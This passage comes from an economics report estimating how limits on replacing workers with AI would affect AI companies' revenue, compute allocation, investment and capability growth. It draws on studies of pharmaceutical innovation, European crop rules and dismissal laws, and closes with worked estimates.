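Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found a much weaker response. They used drug sales in 14 countries and isolated the changes that came from national income and the number of deaths from each group of diseases. Their elasticity was 0.23, or about one additional drug for every $2.5 billion in extra revenue. They suggest that the easiest discoveries may already have been made, and that new competitors reduce profit margins as a market grows.

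*The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two estimates are closer than they look. The United States accounts for about 40 percent of the sales that Dubois and colleagues studied but a much larger share of the profits. If only US sales influenced research, their result would imply an elasticity of 0.58 for US revenue. Each estimate also has a weakness. Acemoglu and Linn left out biologics (medicines made from living cells), which were becoming more important. Dubois and colleagues needed 20 years of sales for each drug but had data only for 1997 to 2007, so they had to estimate sales for between 9 and 19 of the 20 years.

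Filson and colleagues also discuss Blume-Kohout and Sood's study of Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. After Congress added prescription drug coverage in 2003, companies started more early trials of the types of drugs older people use. The table shows how much of the disagreement among these studies comes from what they measured.

| Study | Source of the change | Elasticity as reported | Elasticity for actual US revenue |
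|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Aging and incomes, 1970–2000 | 4 to 6 for drugs with new active ingredients | 1 to 1.5 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Deaths and national income in 14 countries | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.58 |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare drug coverage | 2.4 to 4.7 for early trials | The same, but only for the first years |
| Abbott and Vernon | Simulated price cuts of 10 to 25 percent | 0.4 | 0.6 |
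| Abbott and Vernon | Simulated price cuts of 40 to 50 percent | 1 | 1.4 |

Filson and colleagues conclude that the long-run elasticity is usually between 0.25 and 1.5. The center that published *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* gets some of its funding from the drug industry, which benefits when people believe that lower revenue greatly reduces research. ITIF (2024) lists the Congressional Budget Office's figure as 0.45.

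Abbott and Vernon's simulation suggests that a severe limit would do disproportionately more damage than a mild one. A 20 percent price cut lowers revenue by about 14 percent and the number of new trials by about 8 percent. A 45 percent cut lowers revenue by about 32 percent and new trials by about 45 percent, because many more projects no longer cover their costs. AI investment would follow the same pattern if most planned data centers would still be worth building after a small loss of earnings but not after a large one.

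Blume-Kohout and Sood's large figures may reflect only the initial response. Filson and colleagues argue that when a market grows, companies rush to enter it, and the resulting competition discourages some later research. If a limit on replacing workers had the same effect in reverse, AI investment could fall sharply at first and then partly recover as the remaining developers faced less competition.

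### What companies did with extra vaccine revenue

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Finkelstein studied a more direct kind of government influence through three US policies that had made vaccines against certain diseases more profitable. A fund created in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits, health officials recommended in 1991 that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and Medicare began paying the full cost of flu shots in 1993. She compared vaccine trials for the affected diseases with trials for 26 other diseases.

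Before the policies, companies started about one clinical trial every two years for each affected disease. Afterwards, they started about 1.2 more trials a year for each disease than expected from the comparison with other diseases. For every extra dollar of expected annual revenue, they spent about 6 cents more a year on trials.

That amount is a poor guide to AI spending. It covers only trials of vaccines against the same disease, and companies had few candidates ready to test. In Amodei's stylized example, an AI company spends 33 cents of each dollar of revenue on training. Finkelstein also studied markets that grew. A company that starts a trial when its market grows might not cancel one when its market shrinks, especially if it has already paid for most of that trial.

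Her results are also hard to express as an elasticity. New flu vaccine trials went from none to three a year, which is an infinite percentage increase. Filson and colleagues use a formula that avoids this problem and calculate an elasticity of 14.33 for flu but only 0.44 for hepatitis B.

Finkelstein found no clear increase in animal testing or patents, though her data on these were weaker. Companies may have mostly moved vaccines they already had into human trials, the most expensive stage of development. If AI developers responded similarly, a loss of revenue would affect large training runs before it affected small experiments.

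### Drug price negotiation since 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 is more like a substitution limit, because it reduces what companies can expect to earn from some future products. It lets Medicare negotiate the prices of certain top-selling drugs. The lower prices start at least 9 years after approval for small-molecule drugs (mostly pills) and at least 13 years after approval for biologics.

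In *Research and development intensity and the Inflation Reduction Act's prescription drug provisions*, Frank and Graham (2025) compared large drug companies that relied heavily on Medicare with those that didn't. If the law discouraged research, the first group should have cut research spending more. Instead, its research spending rose slightly more as a share of revenue, though the difference was not statistically significant. That share can rise just because revenue falls, but research spending itself also rose more at the companies most exposed to Medicare, and that difference was statistically significant.

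The data end in 2024, before any negotiated price took effect, and exclude the small companies that depend most on outside investors. The law also increased demand for drugs by limiting what Medicare patients pay, which may have offset the lower prices. A limit on replacing workers with AI would have no such offset unless governments also helped employers buy AI for permitted uses.

The National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group funded by drug companies, reports more damage. Its *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) finds that after the law passed, companies started fewer trials of drugs already on the market. For cancer drugs, these trials fell by 45.3 percent for small molecules and 32.5 percent for biologics, according to McCool's *National Pharmaceutical Council study reveals post-approval oncology trials fall*. BioCentury describes a preprint that found early investment had also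 shifted from small molecules to biologics and away from diseases of old age.

These findings don't necessarily contradict Frank and Graham's. A large company could keep its total research budget while spending less on new uses for an old pill, which now has fewer years to sell at a high price. That shift changes which treatments exist for patients. A similar shift in AI might change much less, because a developer that stopped selling its model as a replacement for call center agents could sell the same model to chemists and would still have a reason to train a better one.

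NPC's earlier research found no matching decline in government-funded trials. Governments don't usually need drug sales to justify research. Public money for military AI could likewise continue after a limit. But it would protect frontier training only to the extent that governments replaced the lost private money, which is far more than most of them spend on AI now.

### Modified crops in Europe

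Drug price rules make some sales less profitable, but Europe's rules on genetically modified crops prevented almost all sales. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Its farmers still grow only one, an insect-resistant maize planted mainly in Spain and Portugal.

Some of the research moved out of Europe. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. It also stopped developing crops intended only for European farmers, including several genetically modified potatoes, but continued developing crops for the Americas. It kept laboratories in Berlin and Ghent, so some of its research stayed in Europe.

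European livestock farmers also import large amounts of feed made from genetically modified soybeans. Seed companies could therefore earn money from European demand without selling seed in Europe. An AI developer could similarly earn money from a country that banned replacing call center agents, if companies responded by sending their calls to an automated center abroad.

The case doesn't show how much research the restrictions prevented worldwide, because nobody can observe what seed companies would have developed with a European market. Public opposition might have kept sales low even without the rules. AI companies would also have less reason than BASF to move or drop products, because a model trained in California can serve customers almost anywhere, while a potato bred for European fields has few buyers elsewhere. The crops are most useful as an example of a limit that lasted decades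 and covered a large, rich market, yet left the technology profitable because farmers in other countries kept buying it.

### Why protecting workers can encourage automation

A limit that protects workers can also create demand for technology that replaces them. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Acemoglu and Linn mention a study of air conditioners that fits his argument. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical model sold at Sears became much cheaper but not much more efficient. Over the next decade, its price changed little but its efficiency improved greatly. According to the study, higher energy prices led to this improvement.

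Several US state courts made labor more expensive in a way economists could study. US employers could traditionally dismiss workers for almost any reason, but state courts began to recognize exceptions in the 1970s. The strictest, called the good-faith exception, lets workers sue if an employer fires them in bad faith, for example to avoid paying a promised commission. Thirteen states adopted it in different years between 1970 and 1999, and two later dropped it. Workers won 68 percent of the wrongful-dismissal cases that went to trial in California between 1980 and 1986, and received $650,000 on average.

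Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian (2012), in *Wrongful Discharge Laws and Innovation*, compared companies in states that adopted the rule with companies elsewhere. They found that it increased the number of patents by 12.2 percent a year. They argue that inventors work harder if the company can't fire them once their project succeeds to keep their share of the reward. As an example, they describe two developers of the *Call of Duty* video games who claimed that their employer, Activision, fired them weeks before it owed them royalties. Activision denied wrongdoing and countersued.

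Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi explain the effect of the same rule differently in *Labor Dismissal Costs and Process Innovation* (2017). They separated patent claims for new products from claims for new ways of producing existing ones. Patenting of production methods rose 7.4 to 11 percent, while patenting of new products barely changed. The increase was larger in industries where work was routine and wages were a large share of costs, which suggests companies were trying to use less labor.

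They also tested whether greater job security for inventors could explain the increase. Some companies employed inventors outside their home state, where the new rule against unfair dismissal didn't protect them. Those inventors' patents on production methods rose too, so job security is unlikely to be the main reason. *Shielding firm value* (Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi, 2022), a later version of the research, found that the rule also led the most innovative companies to buy more equipment and reduce employment.

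European reforms show a similar pattern in reverse. *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) studied countries that weakened protection for temporary workers between 2000 and 2016. Among innovative companies, the share that specialized in improving production methods fell by 35 percent, and the share that introduced new products rose by 15 percent.

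None of this shows that protecting workers increases total investment in technology. Acharya and colleagues found no significant change in research spending, which they took as evidence against the labor-saving explanation. But companies could have shifted money from other research to labor-saving research without changing the total. The effect on innovation also varies among companies. *Penalizing the Underdogs?* finds that employment protection reduces innovation by companies that have fallen behind their competitors, because they can't replace outdated staff and equipment quickly enough.

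The US companies in these studies patented their own production methods, while most employers today would buy AI from a developer. Higher dismissal costs would therefore affect AI companies mainly by increasing demand for their products. That demand would help pay for frontier training only if employers bought frontier models instead of cheaper ones.

### When a ban removes the incentive

In the earlier example, a dismissal law made human agents more expensive than AI, so the call center used AI for new work. Developers who expect many employers to do the same have a reason to build systems they couldn't otherwise sell at a profit. An outright ban on using AI for that work removes this reason, however expensive workers become. The ban has this effect only if it covers the work regardless of who did it before and developers expect it to last.

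Even a complete national ban would leave developers with customers in other countries and in jobs it didn't cover. It could also increase demand for AI in the jobs it didn't cover. A hospital that has to keep all its nurses while their wages rise might try to save money by automating its billing department. None of the studies of dismissal rules tested a ban, so they can't show whether such effects would make up for the lost sales.

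### Using the medicine estimates for AI

Unlike a drug, an AI model serves many markets at once. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to train and would earn $2 billion in each of eight markets. If a limit closed one market, the model would still earn $14 billion and be worth training. A drug designed only for the closed market would earn nothing.

The medicine studies may also overstate how much total research changes, because they compare categories of drugs. If a company moves ten researchers from childhood diseases to heart disease, the gap between the two categories grows by 20 researchers, but the total stays the same. Similarly, if a limit affected only one use of AI, developers could move researchers to other uses of AI. A limit broad enough to make AI in general less profitable could send investors to other industries, which would make AI much more like a shrinking drug category.

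On the other hand, the estimates could understate the effect on spending, because most count new drugs or trials instead of dollars. Suppose a company can develop ten drugs that cost $1 billion, $2 billion and so on up to $10 billion, and each would earn $10 billion. If a smaller market cuts those earnings to $8 billion, the company drops the two most expensive. It develops 20 percent fewer drugs but spends 35 percent less. If the most expensive training runs bring the smallest improvements, a limit could reduce AI investment by more than it slowed progress.

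AI companies would probably respond faster than drug companies, which typically need 10 to 15 years to get from research to an approved drug. AI companies order computing capacity only a year or two ahead.

An elasticity of 0.25 to 1.5 is therefore a rough starting point for AI, with the lower half more plausible for narrow limits and the upper half for broad ones. Under the generous assumptions used earlier, California's laws reserving work for people would block about 0.5 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, that would reduce AI development by about 0.75 percent, which is too small to detect in an industry whose spending roughly doubled this year.

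## Where the money and compute would go, and how much progress would slow

An AI company can do research with chips it rented to serve customers, whereas a drug company can't use unsold pills to discover a new drug. A limit on replacing workers could therefore give AI researchers more compute at first, though it could leave them with less later.

### How many chips could move to research

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much compute could move. Parekh reports that for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2026, the company spent about $60 on research and development and $14.60 on cost of revenue, mainly computing for paying customers. Another $23 went to sales and marketing, which includes computing for free users and fees to cloud partners. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the total compute bill for those six months at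 $8.9 billion, or about $55 per $100 of revenue. Most of it went to research and less than a third to serving customers.

If a limit blocked a fifth of Anthropic's sales, the company would lose $20 of every $100 in revenue and have about $3 worth of idle compute. Research used more than half of the $55 spent on compute but no more than about $40, so the idle chips would give researchers 7 to 11 percent more compute. In Amodei's stylized example, which splits compute evenly, the same loss of sales lets the company increase training by 20 percent. Redirecting idle chips matters less at a company that already uses most of its compute for research.

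Anthropic's research spending has grown more slowly than its revenue. In the first half of 2025, the company spent $159 on research for every $100 of revenue. A year later, it spent $60 for every $100. Revenue grew about 14-fold over that year, so research spending grew a little more than fivefold. Investors had paid for much of the research before customers did, and they might keep paying for a while if sales fell.

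Some people who want to slow AI would move compute the other way, from making models more capable to serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66 percent of its compute to make models more capable. The proposal would cut that share to 20 percent and raise the share for serving customers to 51 percent. Companies would log all their computing and regularly publish how they divided it, and outside auditors would check the figures. A government could combine this cap on capability work with a substitution limit, so that companies couldn't move chips idled by the limit to research.

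### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

OpenAI has shown how quickly researchers can find other uses for chips. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports changes in the computing used for reinforcement learning, training in which a model improves by trial and error. The following week, this computing fell by 59.2 percent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 percent for other models. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decline.

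These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips used for this work and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive.

This is good evidence that chips don't stay idle for long, but these chips moved from one kind of research to another rather than from serving customers to research. Researchers had presumably been using them for what they considered most valuable, so the replacement work may have done less to advance the company's best models. OpenAI had also already arranged to pay for the chips, so the episode doesn't show whether a company would keep buying chips for research after it lost customers.

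### AI that does research

Idle chips are more useful to researchers if AI can do some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future stage, "closing the loop", in which AI agents build and train new models on their own. The company reports that its engineers already ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. These figures rely partly on Claude's own ratings, so they may be biased. AI-driven research used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week in July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated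 Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

In October, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

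The median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Doubling that use for 1,000 researchers would take capacity that OpenAI could otherwise sell for $600 million a year, about 1.5 percent of its annual revenue at the latest quarterly pace. A fairly small loss of sales could therefore free enough computing for a large increase in agent use. Doubling agent use wouldn't double the rate of progress, because people still choose most of the ideas, and The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers criticized the agents' judgment.

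METR, an organization that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. Other ways of analyzing the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

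In its November filing, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven progress, and that it had failed to notice an earlier speedup in its research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It also said it would keep people overseeing the design of frontier models. Because Anthropic expects research to speed up further, it has a strong reason to protect its research compute when sales fall, even if that reduces profit.

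### Who pays for the next chips

Moving chips from serving customers to research helps research only until the company needs new chips. Suppose an AI company has 100 units of compute, with 27 serving customers and 73 doing research, and plans to have 180 units next year. A quarter of its chips wear out each year, so it has to buy 105 units. If a limit then blocks a fifth of its sales, the company can move about 5 units to research, which gives researchers 7 percent more compute.

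If the company responds by cutting its purchases by a fifth, it buys 84 units and has 159 in total the next year. Its remaining customers need 39, leaving 120 for research, 9 percent less than the 131 it would have had without the limit. After another year of smaller purchases, research compute is 15 percent lower. Because companies order 12 to 18 months ahead, the initial gain in research compute could last more than a year.

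The company could avoid this decline by accepting less profit or raising more money. That may be difficult for Anthropic, whose compute costs rose to 58 percent of revenue in the third quarter, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Broadcom, a supplier, has taken on some of the risk of the $63 billion deal, but its backing does not remove the cost of the chips.

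A broad limit could also make compute cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If a limit reduced demand from other companies that use AI chips, rental prices might fall, and frontier developers could rent some of the unused capacity. A developer that spent 20 percent less could still rent the same amount of compute if the price also fell by 20 percent. Spending could therefore fall more than research, although chipmakers would eventually respond to lower prices by making fewer chips.

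### Foreign customers and military contracts

If a national limit blocked revenue, AI companies might replace it by selling more to customers abroad. They already sell to many foreign employers, but those sales wouldn't make up for the loss because the companies would have them with or without the limit.

Developers can find additional customers most easily while compute is scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. While the shortage lasts, waiting customers at home or abroad could use the capacity freed by the limits. Once supply meets demand, developers would have to win new customers or cut prices.

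Military contracts are too small to replace much of the lost revenue unless they grow enormously. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a tenth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue came from replacing workers, a complete ban would cost them a combined $11 billion a year. Even if both had received the full contract amount in a single year, it would replace less than 4 percent of that loss. Governments could spend far more if they saw AI as essential to winning a war, but how much they spent would depend on military competition, not on how much revenue the companies lost.

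### Models that anyone can download

Employers could avoid a tax on commercial AI by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. The closer such models come to the best commercial ones, the more attractive this option is.

If the call center switched to a downloadable model to avoid a tax, it could still replace its 100 agents, but the frontier developer would lose its $3 million. Such switching could therefore reduce frontier investment without protecting jobs. A ban on replacing the agents would be harder to avoid this way, because it would apply whichever model the center used.

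Chinese developers could also continue their research if a limit slowed American ones. In an essay about possible futures for 2028, Anthropic says that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, thanks partly to US export controls. Anthropic benefits from controls on its Chinese rivals, but having fewer chips would still make it harder for those rivals to take the lead. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had been learning from American models through distillation, so even a small gap today wouldn't show how quickly they could advance on their own.

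### How much progress depends on compute

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to complete software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

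Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate what would happen if compute grew more slowly. In their model, compute increases the time horizon in two ways. A larger training run produces a better model, and more experiments lead to better algorithms, which make each training run more effective. With figures from one of their appendices, the relationship is roughly:

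growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experimental compute)

If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, time horizons grow about 0.89 times as fast. Ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long. If a company also ran ten times as many experiments, the time horizon would eventually be 7.7 times as long.

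Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family have similar algorithms but used different amounts of training compute. The predicted pattern explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The largest models gained somewhat less than predicted. Whitfill and colleagues describe the results as consistent with their theory but not decisive.

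If compute spending follows OpenAI's own projection, in which growth slows around 2028, the model forecasts that AI would first reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute had kept growing at its earlier rate. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth has slowed.

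The forecast assumes that compute, rather than researchers, limits the development of new algorithms. When Whitfill and colleagues included human researchers, halving compute growth reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent instead of 50. They also rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms so quickly that progress no longer depends on adding chips.

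More recent evidence weakens the assumption of steady progress. Epoch AI found that top scores on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the acceleration began around April 2024. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. If progress can speed up without a matching increase in compute, it might also continue when compute grows more slowly.

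Unlike human researchers, AI agents that do research need chips to run, so a company's compute limits how many it can use. As agents do more of the work, cutting compute reduces the research workforce as well as the number of experiments. Better algorithms might offset this by letting each chip run more agents, so it is unclear whether automating research makes progress more or less dependent on new chips.

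### How automation pays for more AI

Whitfill and colleagues took future compute spending as given. Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025) also covers where that money comes from. In the model, investment pays for chips and better algorithms, which let AI do more kinds of work. The economy then produces more, and some of the extra output pays for further investment. A substitution limit would interrupt this loop by preventing employers from using some of the AI that developers had built.

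Limits on replacing workers could hold back output by more than the share of jobs they protect. Suppose producing anything requires a fixed mix of tasks, and workers displaced from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If people have to do a tenth of the work, output can grow at most tenfold before the shortage of people holds it back. If a law reserves a fifth of the work for people, the limit falls to fivefold. The effect would be weaker in practice because real businesses can rearrange their work, but *GATE* includes bottlenecks of this general kind.

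*GATE* is less useful for predicting how AI companies would react. It assumes that a benevolent planner sets investment to maximize people's consumption over time, and it has no competing companies that need to make a profit. Epoch AI says the model could be extended to study labor regulation and taxes, but it would also need to include profits, debt and competition to show how investors would respond to a limit.

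### A worked estimate

A simple calculation can combine these steps, though its inputs are illustrative and it is not a forecast:

cut in investment = share of expected revenue from replacing workers × part blocked × coverage × (1 − recapture) × investment response

The part blocked is the share of affected revenue that the limit stops after employers find ways around it. Coverage is the share of the market where the limit applies. Recapture is the share of blocked revenue that AI companies recover by selling AI for permitted uses. An investment response of 1 means investment falls by 1 percent for each 1 percent of expected revenue lost.

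In a moderate case, half of AI companies' expected revenue comes from replacing workers. The limit blocks 40 percent of that revenue where it applies, and it applies to half of the market. The companies recover 30 percent of what they lose. If investment falls 1 percent for each 1 percent drop in expected revenue, it falls by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 1, or 7 percent.

In a severe case, 80 percent of AI companies' expected revenue comes from replacing workers. The limit covers 90 percent of the market and blocks 90 percent of that revenue there, and the companies recover only 10 percent of what they lose. Investment then falls by about 58 percent.

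If spending would otherwise grow 80 percent a year and returns to that rate after the cut, a 7 percent cut delays spending by about six weeks, the time it takes to grow about 7.5 percent and return to its old level. A 58 percent cut delays it by 18 months, because spending has to grow to 2.4 times its reduced level. The table shows what happens when only one input changes.

| Case | Cut in investment | Delay in spending |
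|---|---|---|
| Moderate case | 7.0 percent | 6 weeks |
| Moderate, with 80 percent of revenue from replacing workers | 11.2 percent | 11 weeks |
| Moderate, with 90 percent blocked | 15.8 percent | 15 weeks |
| Moderate, with 90 percent coverage | 12.6 percent | 12 weeks |
| Moderate, with 10 percent recaptured | 9.0 percent | 8 weeks |
| Moderate, with a response of 0.25 | 1.8 percent | 11 days |
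| Moderate, with a response of 1.5 | 10.5 percent | 10 weeks |
| Severe case | 58.3 percent | 18 months |
| Severe, with a response of 0.25 | 14.6 percent | 3 months |

The inputs multiply, so those with the widest plausible ranges matter most. The part blocked makes the largest difference between the moderate and severe cases, followed by coverage. The investment response is even less certain, since the medicine studies support values from 0.25 to 1.5, a sixfold range. Recapture makes the least difference between the two cases, but it could matter much more if AI companies found buyers for nearly all of their unused capacity.

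Even the moderate case assumes a limit far stronger than any existing law. Under the most generous assumptions used earlier, California's laws reserving work for people would reduce AI development by about 0.75 percent, which would delay spending by less than five days. The severe case would require most large economies to enforce a strict limit.

Whitfill and colleagues' model can be used to estimate how these cuts would affect AI capabilities if research compute fell in proportion to investment. An AI system that would otherwise complete eight-hour tasks half the time would instead reach that success rate on tasks of about seven and a half hours in the moderate case and less than four hours in the severe case.

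### Why the delays could be shorter

Faster growth in spending would shorten the delays. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. If spending quadrupled every year, as Anthropic's does, the moderate cut would take less than three weeks to make up and the severe cut less than eight months. Such growth can't continue for long at companies that already spend tens of billions of dollars a year. If underlying growth were only 30 percent a year, the severe cut would take more than three years to make up.

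Chips also improve. If each dollar bought a third more compute every year, 80 percent annual growth in spending would increase compute by 140 percent a year. Compute would then recover from the severe cut in 12 months rather than 18, and from the moderate cut in about four weeks. AI that speeds up research could shorten the delay in capabilities further.

A competitor not subject to the limit could also shorten the worldwide delay. Suppose one is three months behind the restricted leaders. In the moderate case, the leaders would be delayed six weeks and stay ahead. In the severe case, they would be delayed 18 months, and the competitor would take the lead after about three months if it could keep up its earlier pace without their help. The world's best model would then arrive only three months late. If the competitor slowed down because it lacked chips or had relied on copying the leaders,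 the worldwide delay would be between three and 18 months.

### If growth itself slows

A limit could slow investment more by reducing growth every year than by cutting spending once. If spending grew 40 percent a year instead of 80, it would take 6.8 years to reach ten times its current level instead of 3.9, a delay of almost three years. Reaching 100 times the current level would take almost six years longer. A one-time cut of 58 percent, with growth continuing at 80 percent a year, would delay both milestones by 18 months.

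Limits on replacing workers are most likely to slow growth if this is the fastest-growing use of AI. Suppose replacing workers supplies 20 percent of revenue today and grows 120 percent a year, while all other revenue grows 70 percent. Total revenue then grows 80 percent in the first year. A complete ban on replacing workers would initially cut revenue by 20 percent. Five years later, revenue would be 48 percent lower than without the ban.

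The gap could be smaller if developers put the same effort into products for permitted uses and that made sales of those products grow faster. It could be larger if lower revenue led to weaker models, which would attract fewer customers for every use. An estimate based only on current sales would miss both effects.
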